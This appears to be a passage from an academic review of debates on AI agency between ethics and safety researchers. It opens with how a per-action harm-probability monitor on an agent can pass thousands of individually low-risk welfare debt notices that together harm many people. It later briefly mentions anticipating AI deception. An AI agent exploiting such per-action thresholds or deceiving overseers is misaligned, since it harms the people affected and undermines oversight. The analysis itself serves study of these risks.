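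Using a Scientist AI to check an agent's actions would raise another problem that fairness researchers know well. The check would estimate the probability that each proposed action does harm and block any action above a set limit. Suppose a welfare agency sets the limit at 1% and its agent proposes 20,000 debt notices a week, each with a 0.9% chance of seriously harming the recipient. Every notice would pass, and about 180 people would suffer serious harm each week. The check could catch this if it were set up to assess all the notices together, but someone would first have to decide how much harm is acceptable and to whom.

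### Does talk of agency cause harm itself?

Some critics think the language of agency exaggerates what AI can do and hides the people behind it, including poorly paid workers who label data. Chan and colleagues agree that this labour is often exploitative and that systems' apparent agency depends heavily on it.

Chan and colleagues defend the word "agency" because it helps people notice when they hand over control. But none of their four dimensions of agency measures labour, so the word doesn't make the workers behind these systems visible. One dimension, directness of impact, could help if researchers applied it strictly. If a supposedly automatic service relies on remote staff to approve its decisions, it acts less directly than its marketing suggests, and anyone who scored it properly would have to find those staff.

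The word "agency" remains a problem. Mitchell and colleagues prefer "autonomy" because philosophers usually tie agency to beliefs, desires and intentions, which AI systems are not known to have. Bengio and colleagues, however, compare advanced agents to an invasive species and recommend imagining oneself in the AI's position to predict its behaviour. Thinking this way may help researchers anticipate deception, but critics find this kind of language misleading, and Chan and colleagues' definitions avoid it.

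Another objection is that forecasts of rising agency treat technical progress as inevitable. If nothing can stop a technology, its developers seem less accountable and regulation seems pointless. Chan and colleagues answer that someone can campaign to ban a system and also study how to reduce its harm in case the campaign fails.

This answer fits their proposals, since a limit on agency would make no sense if nobody could enforce it. They also attribute the trend mainly to profit, military rivalry and prestige, which people can change. Their wording is less careful when they predict that developers will overcome or ignore the remaining barriers "in the pressure to deploy", without saying what would lead them to expect otherwise. Naming such conditions, for example a law or a loss of investment, would make the forecast harder to mistake for a claim of inevitability.

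The charge of distraction is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues emphasise harm to marginalised people and describe existing harms as serious and ongoing, but they don't show that research on agents would leave enough money and attention for those harms. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of ethics and safety papers, which suggests that safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences by 2025. But more than a fifth of the selected papers came from two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness, and we can't tell from the counts how funders divided their money or what researchers would otherwise have studied.

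How researchers choose their cases may matter more than the systems' overall agency. A programme that ranked systems by overall agency would have put Robodebt near the bottom, despite the harm it did. A joint programme could avoid this by first choosing systems by how many people they might harm and how badly, then measuring their agency.
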